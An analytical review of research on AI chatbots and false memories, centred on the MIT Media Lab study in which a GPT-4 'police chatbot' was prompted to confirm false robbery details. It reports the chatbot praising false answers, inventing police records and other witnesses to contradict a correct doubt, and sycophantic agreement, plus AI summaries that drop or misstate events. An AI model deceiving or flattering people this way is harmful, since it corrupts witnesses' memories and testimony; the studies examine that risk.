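# Chatbots and False Memories in Witness Interviews: The MIT Media Lab Study

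## How the experiment was built, and the memory research behind it

A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that differs from what happened. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that an interviewer can give a witness false memories by asking misleading questions. In 2024 Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and three colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, working with the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus of the University of California, Irvine, tested whether an AI interviewer can do the same, and whether its effect is stronger than that of a written questionnaire. Their interviewer was a chatbot running on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and writes replies. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports that the chatbot did both. People who watched a robbery video and then answered the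 chatbot's questions accepted an average of 1.82 false details out of five, compared with 1.08 for people who got the same questions in a survey and 0.54 for people who had no interview.

How much we can conclude from that depends on what the researchers told the chatbot to do and what they compared it with. Both choices come from older memory research.

### Misleading questions and feedback

People who witness an event and later encounter false information about it tend to include some of that information in their reports. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, report that many hundreds of studies have used the same procedure, in which researchers show people an event, expose them to something false about it, and then ask what they saw. Participants have remembered a yield sign where the film had a stop sign,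 and a brown jacket on a man who wore a green one.

Changing one verb in a question sometimes seems to change what a witness remembers. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, using one of five verbs to describe the collision. The mean estimate was 40.8 mph with "smashed" and 31.8 mph with "contacted". The verb may only have swayed the guesses of students who were unsure of the speed, so Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment with 150 students. A week after showing them a film, they asked whether the students had seen any broken glass, though there was none. Of the 50 students who had been asked the "smashed" question, 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 asked the "hit" question and 6 of the 50 not asked about speed. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people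 perceive and what they learn afterwards merge over time into one memory, and that people can no longer tell which part came from where.

The verb's famous effect on speed estimates has proven difficult to replicate, as Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg note in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?* Rolf Zwaan describes a large international replication attempt, now under way, in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*. The wider misinformation effect is better supported. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2025) repeated the traffic-sign experiment with new materials, and the misled participants again did worse. According to Loftus and colleagues, a wish to please the experimenter may explain some of the difference, but real changes in memory also explain a substantial part.

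The MIT group modelled its survey on a slightly later experiment. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, showed 150 students a three-minute film shot from inside a car that eventually hits a baby carriage. One group then filled in a booklet with five misleading questions hidden among 40 harmless ones. A misleading question takes a false detail for granted, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" when the film had no school bus. Because the question is about the children, a student could answer yes or no without disputing the bus. Another group got direct questions about the same five objects ("Did you see a school bus in the film?"), and a control group got only the 40 harmless questions. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions. Students who had been asked the misleading questions said yes 29.2% of the time, compared with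 15.6% for those who had already been asked the direct questions and 8.4% for the control group.

Psychologists usually attribute false memories from misleading questions to source monitoring errors. The witness remembers a detail but not where it came from, and so mistakes something the interviewer mentioned for part of the scene. Repeating a false detail makes people more likely to accept it. In an experiment by Mitchell and Zaragoza (1996), described by Loftus and colleagues, people watched a film of a burglary and were then questioned. Those who were given false details three times during questioning were clearly more likely to accept them than those who were given them once.

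An interviewer's response to an answer can also affect what a witness remembers. In *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), Zaragoza and four colleagues pressed people to make up answers to questions about things that had never happened in a film they had watched. The interviewer then told them that some of these invented answers were right, which psychologists call confirmatory feedback. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, this feedback made people more likely to remember their inventions as real events, and more confident about them. Loftus made the same point about chatbots in an interview for The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*: "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them." Loftus added that positive feedback makes people more likely to accept an answer, whether it is true or false.

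### The procedure

Chan and colleagues recruited adults fluent in English through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. They wanted 200 complete responses, 50 per group, and fixed that number in advance. Another 39 people failed the attention checks in the first session, and the researchers recruited others to take their place. (They give no breakdown of the 39 by group, so there is no way to check whether one version of the task lost more people than another.)

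The participants did not know that the study was about false memory. The researchers told them it was about what happens when people view video coverage of a crime. Participants first watched two and a half minutes of closed-circuit television footage of a real armed robbery at the Sayford Supermarket in April 2019. The footage had no sound, and they could not pause it. They then rated their emotional state on a picture scale and played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes, to create a delay between the video and the next stage.

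The researchers then split them at random into four groups. The control group had no interview. The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions in Google Forms. The pre-scripted chatbot group got the same questions one at a time in a chat window, with no comment on the answers. The generative chatbot group also got them in a chat window, but GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote a reply to each answer. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were dealing with an AI police chatbot.

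Twenty of the questions were ordinary, such as whether it was dark outside or whether a security guard was present. The other five were misleading, and each contained one false detail that a later test question would check.

| False detail | What the interview question asked | What the test question asked |
|---|---|---|
| A car | Whether a security camera stood in front of the store, where the robbers left the car | Whether the robbers came by car |
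| A knife | Whether the male customer resisted when the robber drew a knife | Whether the robber threatened the customer with a knife |
| A backpack | Whether the robber tried to take anything else after putting the cash in a backpack | Whether the robber put cash in a backpack |
| A brown hoodie | Whether the cashier gave the money to the robber in the brown hoodie | Whether one of the robbers wore a brown hoodie |
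| A tattoo | Whether the customer at the counter got down when the robber with the tattoo made threats | Whether one of the robbers had a tattoo |

After the interview, participants did a second filler activity for two and a half minutes and completed a short questionnaire on how demanding the task had been. Then all four groups took the memory test. It had 25 questions, five of them about the false details, and participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). The researchers counted any answer above the midpoint of 4 on those five questions as a false memory, and used how far it was above 4 to measure the person's confidence in it. The session ended with questions about age, gender, education, experience with AI and interest in crime investigations. The whole session lasted 30 to 45 minutes.

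About a week later, the researchers invited the participants back to recall the video and retake the test. Six did not return, which left 49 people in the control group, 48 in the survey group, 48 in the pre-scripted chatbot group and 49 in the generative chatbot group.

Chan and colleagues publicly registered three hypotheses beforehand. They expected that the generative chatbot would produce more false memories than the survey, that it would produce more than the pre-scripted chatbot, and that age, gender and education would alter the size of the effect. The questions about confidence and changes over the week were exploratory.

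### What the researchers told the chatbot to do

Chan and colleagues say in one passage that the generative chatbot was prompted to agree with the participant and reinforce the answer, but their fuller account of the prompt shows that it was also told to contradict some answers. GPT-4 had to assess each answer in no more than 60 words. If the answer was correct, or matched the false detail in one of the five misleading questions, GPT-4 was to call it "in line with the evidence" or something similar. If the answer went against what the prompt presented as fact, GPT-4 was to call it "not in line with the evidence" or "not consistent with what most people said". With a probability of 0.8, GPT-4 was also told to confirm events in detail, perhaps with extra observations, and with a probability of 0.2 it was told to stress how much specific details matter to understanding the crime.

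On the twenty ordinary questions, these instructions amount to marking answers against a key. A participant who remembered the video fairly well would therefore have received mostly accurate feedback, which presumably made the feedback on the questions about cars and tattoos easier to believe.

Chan and colleagues print two exchanges. In one, the chatbot asked about the security camera in front of the store where the robbers left their car, though the robbers had come on foot. The participant typed only "yes". The chatbot replied, "Your answer is correct", and repeated that there was a camera where the robbers had dropped off the car. It suggested that the camera had probably caught the robbers' vehicle and possibly their faces, called this potential key evidence, and praised the participant's attention to detail. The chatbot mentioned the car three times, once in its question and twice in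 its reply, and made it part of a police theory of the case.

The other exchange began with the question about the customer and the robber with the tattoo. No robber had a tattoo, and the participant came close to noticing this, answering, "I'm not sure there was a robber with a tattoo." The chatbot replied that this did not "coincide with the records we have", and added that the tattoo might have been hard to notice and that only a small percentage of people had observed it. On the memory test afterwards, the participant reported having seen a tattoo on one of the robbers. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, and they don't report how many doubting witnesses received similar replies or how many of those went on to accept the false detail.

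Chan and colleagues call sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with a user whether or not the user is right, a critical factor in participants' confidence in their false memories. The camera exchange looks like sycophancy, but the researchers' prompt told the chatbot to agree, so the exchange cannot show how readily GPT-4 would have agreed without that instruction. Sycophancy cannot explain the tattoo exchange, because there the chatbot contradicted the participant's doubt, which was correct. Like a detective bluffing a witness, it cited police records and other witnesses' accounts that did not exist.

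### What each comparison isolates

Comparing the survey group with the control group nearly isolates the effect of misleading questions. However, the control group answered no interview questions at all, whereas Loftus had given her control group the 40 harmless ones. The survey group therefore also answered twenty ordinary questions that the control group did not, and probably took the test some minutes later.

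The pre-scripted chatbot and the survey used identical wording. The chatbot condition differed in its chat window and in participants' belief that the questions came from an AI police chatbot.

The study's claim about LLMs rests on comparing the generative chatbot with the pre-scripted one, but the two differed in several ways. Only the generative chatbot gave a verdict on every answer; the pre-scripted one gave none. The generative chatbot also repeated the false detail, built on it, praised people who accepted it and contradicted at least some who did not. Older research suggests that confirmation could increase false memories without any elaboration, and so could repetition. Chan and colleagues write that their set-up isolates the effect of each interaction method. That is fair if a method means all of these behaviors together, but the experiment cannot show which of them caused the difference.

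Some accounts of the study describe comparisons it did not make. The generative chatbot asked fixed questions and varied only its replies, but Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, in a passage that MIT News quotes, suggested that it was powerful because it tailored each question to the participant's earlier answers. The study compared the chatbots with a Google form, which Loftus and colleagues described a year later as a more conventional way of interviewing. A reader could easily take that to mean an interview by a police officer.

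Chan and colleagues tested an LLM instructed to mislead people. No group in the experiment had a human interviewer, and none talked to an LLM left to its default behaviour or told to stay neutral, as some later experiments have arranged. The LLM misled people more than the questions alone did, but a person reading out the same replies, or a fixed script, might have misled them as much. A fixed script would have been easy to add, because the pre-scripted chatbot already had the questions and needed only a stock line after each answer confirming the false detail.

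## What the experiment found, at once and after a week

Chan and colleagues tested participants' memory twice, immediately and a week later. The generative chatbot group accepted more false details than the survey group both times, but the gap was about half as large after a week. The table shows how many of the five false details each group accepted on average, with the percentage in brackets.

| Group | Same session | A week later |
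|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) |
| Survey | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) |
| Pre-scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) |

### The first test

Both of the study's headline ratios come from the first test. The generative group's 1.82 is 3.4 times the control group's 0.54, reported as "over 3 times", and 1.7 times the survey group's 1.08.

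The percentages are shares of answers, not of people. The 50 people in the generative group answered five critical questions each, and 91 of their 250 answers (36.4%) counted as false memories. Chan and colleagues describe the figure as a share of answers in their abstract, but in their results they write that 36.4% of users were misled. Aditya Suri, one of the lead authors, makes the same mistake on a web page about the project, *AI and False Memories (Bachelor’s Thesis)*. The paper doesn't include the number of people who accepted at least one false detail, but the average and spread it gives for the generative group are possible only if at least 36 of the 50 did.

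People interviewed by the generative chatbot accepted significantly more false details than those who took the survey (P = 0.0115) or used the pre-scripted chatbot (P = 0.0395), as the researchers had predicted when they registered the study. A P value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually treat anything under 0.05 as significant. All three interviewed groups also accepted significantly more false details than the control group. The pre-scripted chatbot and survey groups did not differ significantly (P = 0.594), so there is no clear sign that a chat window and a police label had an effect of their own.

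The comparison between the two chatbots matters most for any claim about LLMs, but it is the weaker of the two results. Researchers usually adjust their P values when they make several comparisons, because each one is another chance for a fluke. Chan and colleagues name the strict Bonferroni correction in their methods section but use a milder one, Benjamini–Hochberg, in their results. Calculated from the published values, a Bonferroni correction for all six comparisons would put the generative chatbot's lead over the survey at about P = 0.046 and its lead over the pre-scripted chatbot at about 0.20. Bonferroni is arguably too strict for a prediction registered in advance, but the evidence that GPT-4's replies added to the effect of the questions is statistically significant only under the milder correction.

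### A week later

The generative group's number of false memories barely changed over the week, while the control group's nearly doubled (P = 0.0026) and the survey group's rose by about a third (P = 0.010). The generative group still had more false memories than the survey group, but the gap fell from 14.8 percentage points to 7.6.

Chan and colleagues report the one-week comparisons between groups only in their supplement. At one week, the generative group still accepted significantly more false details than the control group (P = 0.0012), but no longer significantly more than the survey group (P = 0.148) or the pre-scripted chatbot group (P = 0.100).

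The results after a week don't show that those leads had disappeared, because with about 49 people in each group, the experiment could miss a real difference of moderate size. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval for the lead over the survey that runs from just below zero to about 0.83 false details. That range includes both no lead and the 0.74 measured a week earlier. The lead over the pre-scripted chatbot shrank only slightly, from 0.48 details to 0.42, but it was no longer statistically significant.

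Chan and colleagues conclude that false memories from chatbots may be more stable over time. They suggest that because a conversation is more engaging and elaborate than a form, people encode its false details more firmly and the memories last longer. In their 2025 review, Loftus and colleagues also write that the false memories persisted, which is true on average.

The evidence for the claim of greater stability is weaker. False memories did not become less common in any group, so the experiment can't show that one kind resists decay better than another. The researchers also tested each group's change separately but did not test whether the changes differed from each other, and a significant rise in one group alongside a non-significant rise in another does not establish a difference. The number of false memories in the pre-scripted group stayed nearly as steady as in the generative group,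 even though the pre-scripted group got no feedback, so GPT-4's replies are unlikely to have kept the generative group's count level.

The steady average probably also hides a good deal of movement. The test statistic that Chan and colleagues publish for the generative group fits a group in which about 27 of the 49 people accepted a different number of false details the second time, with the rises and falls cancelling out. (This is a back-calculation that assumes they ran the test in the usual way.)

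The rise in the control group also needs explaining, since nobody had tried to mislead those people. Chan and colleagues suggest source monitoring errors, caused by the interview's suggestions or by people's own imagination, but the control group had no interview. The first memory test is a more likely source of the suggestions, though this is an inference that the study did not test. In that test, everyone answered questions about whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car, or a robber with a tattoo, and those ideas may have felt familiar a week later. In a similar result from Loftus (1975), students who had already answered direct questions about absent objects said yes to them a week later nearly twice as often as students who had not.

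Chan and colleagues point out that their survey group's 29.2% after a week is the same as Loftus's figure for misleading questions in the older experiment. But Loftus's control group, which had taken no earlier test, stood at 8.4%, while the control group in Chan and colleagues' study stood at 20.4%. As a result, their survey group no longer differed significantly from their control group (P = 0.093), although the survey had produced a clear misinformation effect on the first day. If the first test did contaminate the control group, the one-week comparisons with that group understate the effects of all three interviews. A control group tested only once, after a week, would have helped to settle this.

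### How sure people were

Chan and colleagues measured confidence by how far an answer was above 4, so a hesitant 5 scored 1 and a "definitely yes" (7) scored 3. An answer that did not count as a false memory scored 0.

At the first test, the average score was 1.02 in the generative group, 0.84 in the survey group, 0.81 in the pre-scripted group and 0.48 in the control group. All three interviewed groups scored significantly higher than the control group, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Chan and colleagues nevertheless write at the start of their results that the generative chatbot increased confidence compared with the other interventions.

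These averages are hard to interpret. Every false memory scores at least 1, so an average below 1 must include zeros, presumably from people who had no false memories. Suppose that the people who accept any false details score 1.4 on average, whichever group they are in. If a third of one group and three-quarters of another accept any, the group averages will be about 0.47 and 1.05, and the second group will look more than twice as confident even though the people in it who accepted false details are no surer. Those are close to the real scores of the control and generative groups. The finding that the chatbot doubled confidence may therefore largely restate the finding that it produced more false memories. An average taken only over people who had at least one would have kept the two apart. (The published standard errors also imply that the averages cover between 44 and 48 people in each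 group, not 50, and the researchers do not explain whom they left out.)

After a week, the generative group's score was 1.12, significantly higher than the control group's 0.68 (P = 0.004) and the pre-scripted group's 0.79 (P = 0.034). Its difference from the survey group's 0.78 was just short of significant (P = 0.054). The difference between the generative and pre-scripted groups is the only significant one between the two chatbots at the second test, and it is hard to interpret for the same reason. The control group's score rose significantly over the week, enough that the survey and pre-scripted groups no longer differed significantly from it. The score would rise this way if more control participants had a false memory, even if none of them felt sure of it.

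Confidence in true memories did not differ significantly between groups at either test. It fell in every group over the week, with group averages of 2.14 to 2.28 at the first test and 2.01 to 2.17 at the second. Chan and colleagues take this similarity between groups as a sign that the misinformation affected only the details it targeted. However, they do not report how many of the twenty ordinary questions each group got right. The generative chatbot gave mostly accurate feedback on its own ordinary questions, so it may have improved people's memory for other parts of the robbery without the published results showing it.

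### Who accepted more false details

The third registered prediction was that age, gender and education would alter the chatbots' effect on false memories. None had a significant effect (P = 0.29 for age, 0.30 for education and 0.19 for men compared with women). Chan and colleagues nonetheless write that their findings support the prediction, because three other characteristics had significant effects. People accepted more false details at the first test if they had less experience with chatbots, more experience with AI in general, or more interest in crime investigations.

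This analysis doesn't really test the prediction. To show that a trait makes people more vulnerable to a chatbot, researchers have to show that the gap between the chatbot group and the other groups is wider among people with that trait, which statisticians call an interaction. None of the 17 coefficients in the published table is an interaction with the type of interview. The table shows who tended to have more false memories. An interest in crime might make people just as prone to accept a false detail from a paper form as from a chatbot.

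Chan and colleagues did not correct these 17 results for the number of tests. Even if none of the characteristics mattered, about one test in twenty would come out significant by chance, so one false positive among 17 would not be surprising. After a Bonferroni correction, the two results for experience with technology would still be significant, but the one for interest in crime (P = 0.012) would not.

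These two results are an odd pair, because people who know a lot about AI have usually also used chatbots. Each coefficient holds the other kind of experience constant, so the people most at risk on this analysis would be those who know AI well but have seldom talked to a chatbot. There may not have been many of them in the sample. They may be unaware of the errors chatbots make, as Chan and colleagues suggest, but regressions also often produce opposite results for two overlapping questions when their effects are hard to separate. I would want to see the pattern in a second sample before anyone used it to decide which witnesses need protecting.

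### Memory or deference

Chan and colleagues counted a "yes" as a false memory, but people can say yes without remembering anything. After a police chatbot says that the records mention a tattoo, a witness who doesn't remember one might reasonably trust the records and answer yes.

Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza raised a version of this problem in 1985, when they objected that misinformation experiments had not shown any damage to the original memory. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) explain the objection with a witness who saw a hammer, later heard about a screwdriver and reports a screwdriver. The witness may never have noticed the hammer, may remember both tools but trust the later information more, or may remember neither and guess. When McCloskey and Zaragoza had people choose between the original item and a new one, without the suggested item as an option, misled people did as well as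 those who had not been misled. In their reply, Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) granted that people might pick a suggested item because of demand characteristics, which are cues about what the experimenter wants to hear.

A later reply is the closest to the 2024 test because it used yes-or-no questions. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, showed 72 students slides of an office theft that included, for example, a Coke can on a desk. The students then read an account that mentioned a 7-Up can, and answered separate true-or-false questions about each brand after being told to go by the slides. They accepted the planted item 62% of the time. They recognized the original 43% of the time, compared with 65% when the account had named no brand. They were also more confident when they wrongly accepted the planted item than when they correctly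 rejected it. Guessing would not produce that confidence, but trust in the written account might.

Damage to original memories is less of an issue in the 2024 study, because most of its false details added to the scene rather than replacing part of it. It is harder to rule out that participants were deferring to the interviewer. The test questions began with "Did you see", which asks about memory rather than belief, but the published procedure includes no warning that the interviewer might have been wrong and no question about where people had learned each detail. Loftus and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis by Blank and Launay in which warnings given after the misinformation cut its effect by nearly half, though results ranged from no benefit to complete elimination of the effect. The generative chatbot claimed that records and other witnesses supported it, so its group may well have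 included more people who were deferring than the survey group did. A small piece of evidence against this is that participants' ratings of the AI's trustworthiness did not significantly predict their false memories (P = 0.40).

A week later, participants filled in a separate online survey with no chatbot present, and the generative group still accepted 1.84 false details on average. This makes it less likely that they were saying yes just to avoid contradicting the chatbot. But anyone who had believed the chatbot the first time had no new reason to doubt it, and some people may have repeated answers they remembered giving.

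### One video and five questions

All the results come from one video and five false details, some of which were probably easier to accept than others. People may expect a robber to put cash in a backpack. The ordinary interview questions mentioned robbers in green and gray hoodies, so a "yes" to the brown hoodie could simply be a mistake about color. Chan and colleagues do not break the results down by detail, so one or two details could account for much of the chatbot's lead.

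The paper also reports P values inconsistently in two places, though neither discrepancy changes a conclusion. The text and the supplement assign the same three P values for confidence at the first test to different pairs of groups, and the P value for experience with chatbots is 0.00341 in the text but 0.000341 in the table.

According to Suri's page, the team submitted the paper to *Science Advances* in August 2024. In November 2026, the MIT Media Lab's project page still listed it as a preprint, alongside two related studies that had appeared in conference proceedings. The raw data and analysis scripts are public, but nobody appears to have published a re-analysis.

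## Other experiments on AI, misinformation and witness memory

Chan and colleagues tested only one kind of LLM interviewer, which they had instructed to confirm false details. Other experiments help show how much of its effect came from that instruction. One tested an honest chatbot as well as a misleading one, another examined mistakes that AI systems make when nobody intends them to mislead, and two tested chatbots built to follow good interviewing practice. Because the experiments used different events and memory tests, comparisons within each one are more useful than comparing their scores with the 1.82 false details out of five in the robbery study.

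### Chatbots told to mislead

Four of the six researchers behind the robbery study went on to test honest and misleading versions of the same chatbot. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and later answer questions about it. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. Each person read about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK, then did a short filler task. A control group of 36 had no contact with AI. The other four groups, also of 36 people each, either read a summary of the article written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, or discussed the article with it. One summary group and one discussion group got an honest version, while the other two got a version that mixed false points with true ones.

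The memory test had 15 questions, each about whether a particular point had appeared in the article. Ten were about real points and five were about the misinformation, and people could answer yes, no or unsure.

The robbery study had no honest chatbot, so everyone who talked to a chatbot was also exposed to falsehoods. If conversation alone caused false memories, perhaps by distracting people or blurring who said what, an honest chatbot should have caused them too, but it does not seem to have done so. People who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories of any group and recalled the fewest real points. According to Hedrih, the misleading summary group had only slightly more false memories than the control and honest groups, which implies that people who talked to the honest chatbot had about as many as the control group.

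The size of the effect is less certain. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, a blog post on the study, puts the rate of false memories after the misleading chatbot at 2.92 times the control group's. In their abstract, the researchers say only that the chatbot produced significantly higher rates. They also say that the misleading summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that this increase was too small to rule out chance. With 36 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the summary.

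According to the blog post, the chatbot introduced its misinformation while discussing the shoplifting article. It mentioned rumors that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked what the participant thought about balancing security and privacy. Loftus's 1975 school-bus question also introduced misinformation in passing.

Misinformation may therefore be more persuasive in conversation than in a page of text. But a chatbot can also repeat a false point several times, and people may spend longer on a discussion than on a summary, so the chatbot may have had a larger effect than the summary partly because it exposed people to more misinformation.

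The test question was better than the one in the robbery study, because a participant who believed the rumor about the grants but remembered that it came from the chatbot should have answered that it was not in the article. Simple trust in the chatbot therefore explains the results less fully here, although some people may have assumed that the chatbot was describing the article accurately. In the robbery study, confidence in true memories was much the same in every group, but here people who talked to the misleading chatbot were less sure of their true memories than people in the honest groups. The researchers tested memory only once, soon after the conversation, and participants had read an article rather than seen an event.

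In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), the same five researchers showed 200 people a set of images. A few minutes later, each person saw either the same images, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. According to the MIT Media Lab, people who saw videos of the edited images had 2.05 times as many false recollections as people who saw the originals again, and were 1.19 times as confident in them. Flam notes in *AI doesn't just lie* that the researchers had told participants from the start that they would see AI-made content.

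### Summaries with mistakes in them

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) first examined how often ordinary AI systems mislead people, which an experiment with a deliberately misleading chatbot cannot show. They then tested how a mistaken summary affects memory.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the audit in detail. The researchers started with two 25-second animated clips of a red car approaching a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The clips were nearly identical, but one had a stop sign at the junction and the other a yield sign. They gave each clip five times to ChatGPT-5.5 and five times to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older low-cost Google model, which produced 20 summaries. Their prompt asked for a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words, with no speculation.

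Nineteen of the 20 summaries left out the collision. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details, and each contained 7 to 21 mistakes. Sixty percent added things not in the clip, such as extra vehicles or pedestrians. According to one, the pedestrian never entered the road.

These numbers come from two very similar animations, two models and one prompt, so they are weak evidence of how often AI systems in general get a summary wrong. Describing a video is also a different task from summarizing what a witness has said. Still, the models missed the main event almost every time without being told to mislead.

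For the memory experiment, the researchers showed people one of the clips and brought them back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary and take a 12-question test. Of the 331 people who finished both sessions, 328 passed the attention checks. One question was which of the two signs had stood at the junction. People who had read an accurate summary got it right 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. People remembered the rest of the scene well, and 96.6% remembered whether it was day or night.

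The researchers introduced the errors in the misleading summaries themselves. They took AI-written summaries, cut the sentences about details that differed between the clips and spliced in text from other AI summaries, so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign and vice versa. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an AI-written summary gets one detail wrong. The most common failure in the audit was leaving things out, but nobody tested whether a summary that omits a collision makes people forget that they saw one.

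The gap of 39 percentage points also overstates the damage that the misleading summary did. Some of the gap must come from the accurate summary, which gave its readers the right answer shortly before the test. Everybody read a summary, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would still have remembered the sign after a day or two without one.

SmarterArticles describes 44.8% as worse than a coin toss. The figure is below 50%, but if the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error includes 50%. The result still suggests more than forgetting. Some people presumably remembered the real sign and chose it. If so, the others must have picked the wrong sign more than half the time. It is harder to say whether they remembered seeing the wrong sign or trusted the summary, because the test offered only the real sign and the wrong one. McCloskey and Zaragoza objected to this kind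 of test in 1985.

The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that both groups accepted the false sign at the same rate. People who trusted AI less, or were more familiar with it, were no less likely to be misled. This study did not find the robbery study's link between false memories and experience with AI, which is a reason to doubt that link, though the two studies may have measured experience differently.

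A plain summary had a large effect in this experiment and an uncertain one in *Slip Through the Chat*. Timing may explain some of the difference. Participants in *Slip Through the Chat* saw the misinformation within minutes of reading the original article, while Sim and colleagues' participants had watched the car clip a day or two earlier and read the summary immediately before the test. SmarterArticles recounts a 1978 study in which Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns found that misleading information did more harm when people received it just before the test than just after the event. Sim and colleagues' experiment shows that AI-written text can alter what people report without any conversation, praise or feedback.

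### Chatbots designed to interview well

Psychologists were building chatbots to help witnesses before LLM chatbots were widely available. Many based their designs on the cognitive interview, a police interviewing method that relies on free recall and open questions and avoids suggestion. Minhas, Elphick and Shaw (2021), in *Protecting victim and witness statement*, adapted part of this method for a chatbot that asked people to picture the scene again and report everything they could, however trivial. The chatbot followed a mostly fixed sequence of questions and did not use an LLM. It used spaCy, a language-processing tool, to pick out keywords for follow-up questions, so if a witness mentioned Mike, it asked for more about him.

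The researchers showed participants a video, just under two minutes long, of a man harassing a woman at work. Each participant was then randomly assigned one of four text-based tools and asked to report what had happened as if they were the victim. The first tool asked one open question. The second was a questionnaire based on the cognitive interview, and the third, a basic chatbot, asked the same questions one at a time. The fourth was the chatbot with tailored follow-up questions. The researchers excluded 34 people, nearly all for misunderstanding the task or answering the first question with a single sentence, which left 127. The table gives the average number of details each group reported.

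| Tool | Correct details | Extra descriptive details | Incorrect details |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open question | 14.17 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Questionnaire | 16.68 | 1.91 | 2.44 |
| Basic chatbot | 15.83 | 1.97 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot with tailored follow-ups | 17.88 | 4.09 | 1.48 |

Minhas and colleagues claim too broadly in their abstract that the tailored chatbot elicited more accurate information than the other tools. On the standard tests, it elicited significantly more correct details than the single open question (P = 0.04), but not significantly more than the questionnaire or the basic chatbot. It did elicit significantly more descriptive details than all three. Minhas and colleagues had no human interviewer for comparison, and they note that their funder, All Turtles, supported the work on behalf of Spot, a commercial reporting chatbot that one of the three researchers had helped create.

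The questionnaire and the basic chatbot presented the same questions in different formats and did not differ significantly in correct or incorrect details.

A later experiment did include human interviewers. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) tested a chatbot that takes a brief first account from a witness soon after a crime. ChatCharlie sends set questions, times its messages to feel like a conversation and stores the typed answers. It is not an LLM either, and Dando and Adam mention an AI version only as a future possibility. They modeled its questions on first-account guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. The questions mixed open invitations with closed questions and were not designed to mislead.

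Ninety people watched a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, 30 gave a first account to ChatCharlie and 30 gave one to a person, while the other 30 gave none. A week later the same human interviewer questioned all 90 in depth, first inviting them to recall the event freely and then asking more specific questions. The researchers compared each account with a list of 111 details from the video. They counted a detail as an error if the witness misdescribed something in the video, such as the color of a jacket, and as a confabulation if the witness reported something that was not in it.

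| First account | Correct details after a week | Errors | Confabulations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCharlie | 56.67 | 6.57 | 0.87 | 88.9% |
| In person | 52.47 | 4.40 | 1.63 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.17 | 5.97 | 0.73 | 85.2% |

People who had an early interview with either ChatCharlie or a human later recalled more correct details than people who had given no first account. The increase was nearly 50% for ChatCharlie, and the small difference between it and a human interviewer was not significant. Dando and Adam attribute the benefit to practice. New memories are fragile, and recalling them soon afterwards helps to stabilize them. If they are right, the chatbot helped by getting people to recall the event, as the human interviewers did.

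The results for mistakes are more mixed. ChatCharlie's group made about two more errors per person than the in-person group, and the difference was significant in the specific-question part of the later interview. Dando and Adam write that both early interviews reduced confabulations compared with having none, but the averages in their table show the reverse. The P values in the text probably have the wrong labels. Recalculating them from the published averages and spreads gives almost the same three values if the in-person group is the one that differed from both of the others. In that case, the early interview with a person slightly increased confabulation and the interview with ChatCharlie did not. Either way, the difference is less than one extra invented detail per witness.

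People who gave their first account in person also rated their confidence in it higher, at 3.47 out of 5 compared with 2.80 for the ChatCharlie group. They did not recall significantly more than that group, and confidence did not predict accuracy at either stage.

None of this shows that a well-designed chatbot protects witnesses against misinformation, because nobody tried to mislead the witnesses. Dando and Adam could have tested this by adding false details to the interview held a week later and checking whether people who had given an early account were better at rejecting them.

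### What the questions contain and who asks them

Across these experiments, the content of the questions and feedback seems to matter more than whether they appear in a chat window. Moving the same questions from a form to a chat window made no significant difference in the robbery study or in Minhas and colleagues' experiment. Replacing a human interviewer with ChatCharlie did not significantly change how much people correctly recalled. Changing the content did make a difference when a chatbot discussing an article added false points and when a summary named the wrong road sign.

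Conversation may still be harmful. A chatbot can respond to each answer, repeat a false detail and reassure a hesitant witness, none of which a printed form can do. *Slip Through the Chat* suggests that this can make misinformation more effective. A human interviewer can do all of this too, and these experiments cannot show whether an LLM is more persuasive than a person using the same words.

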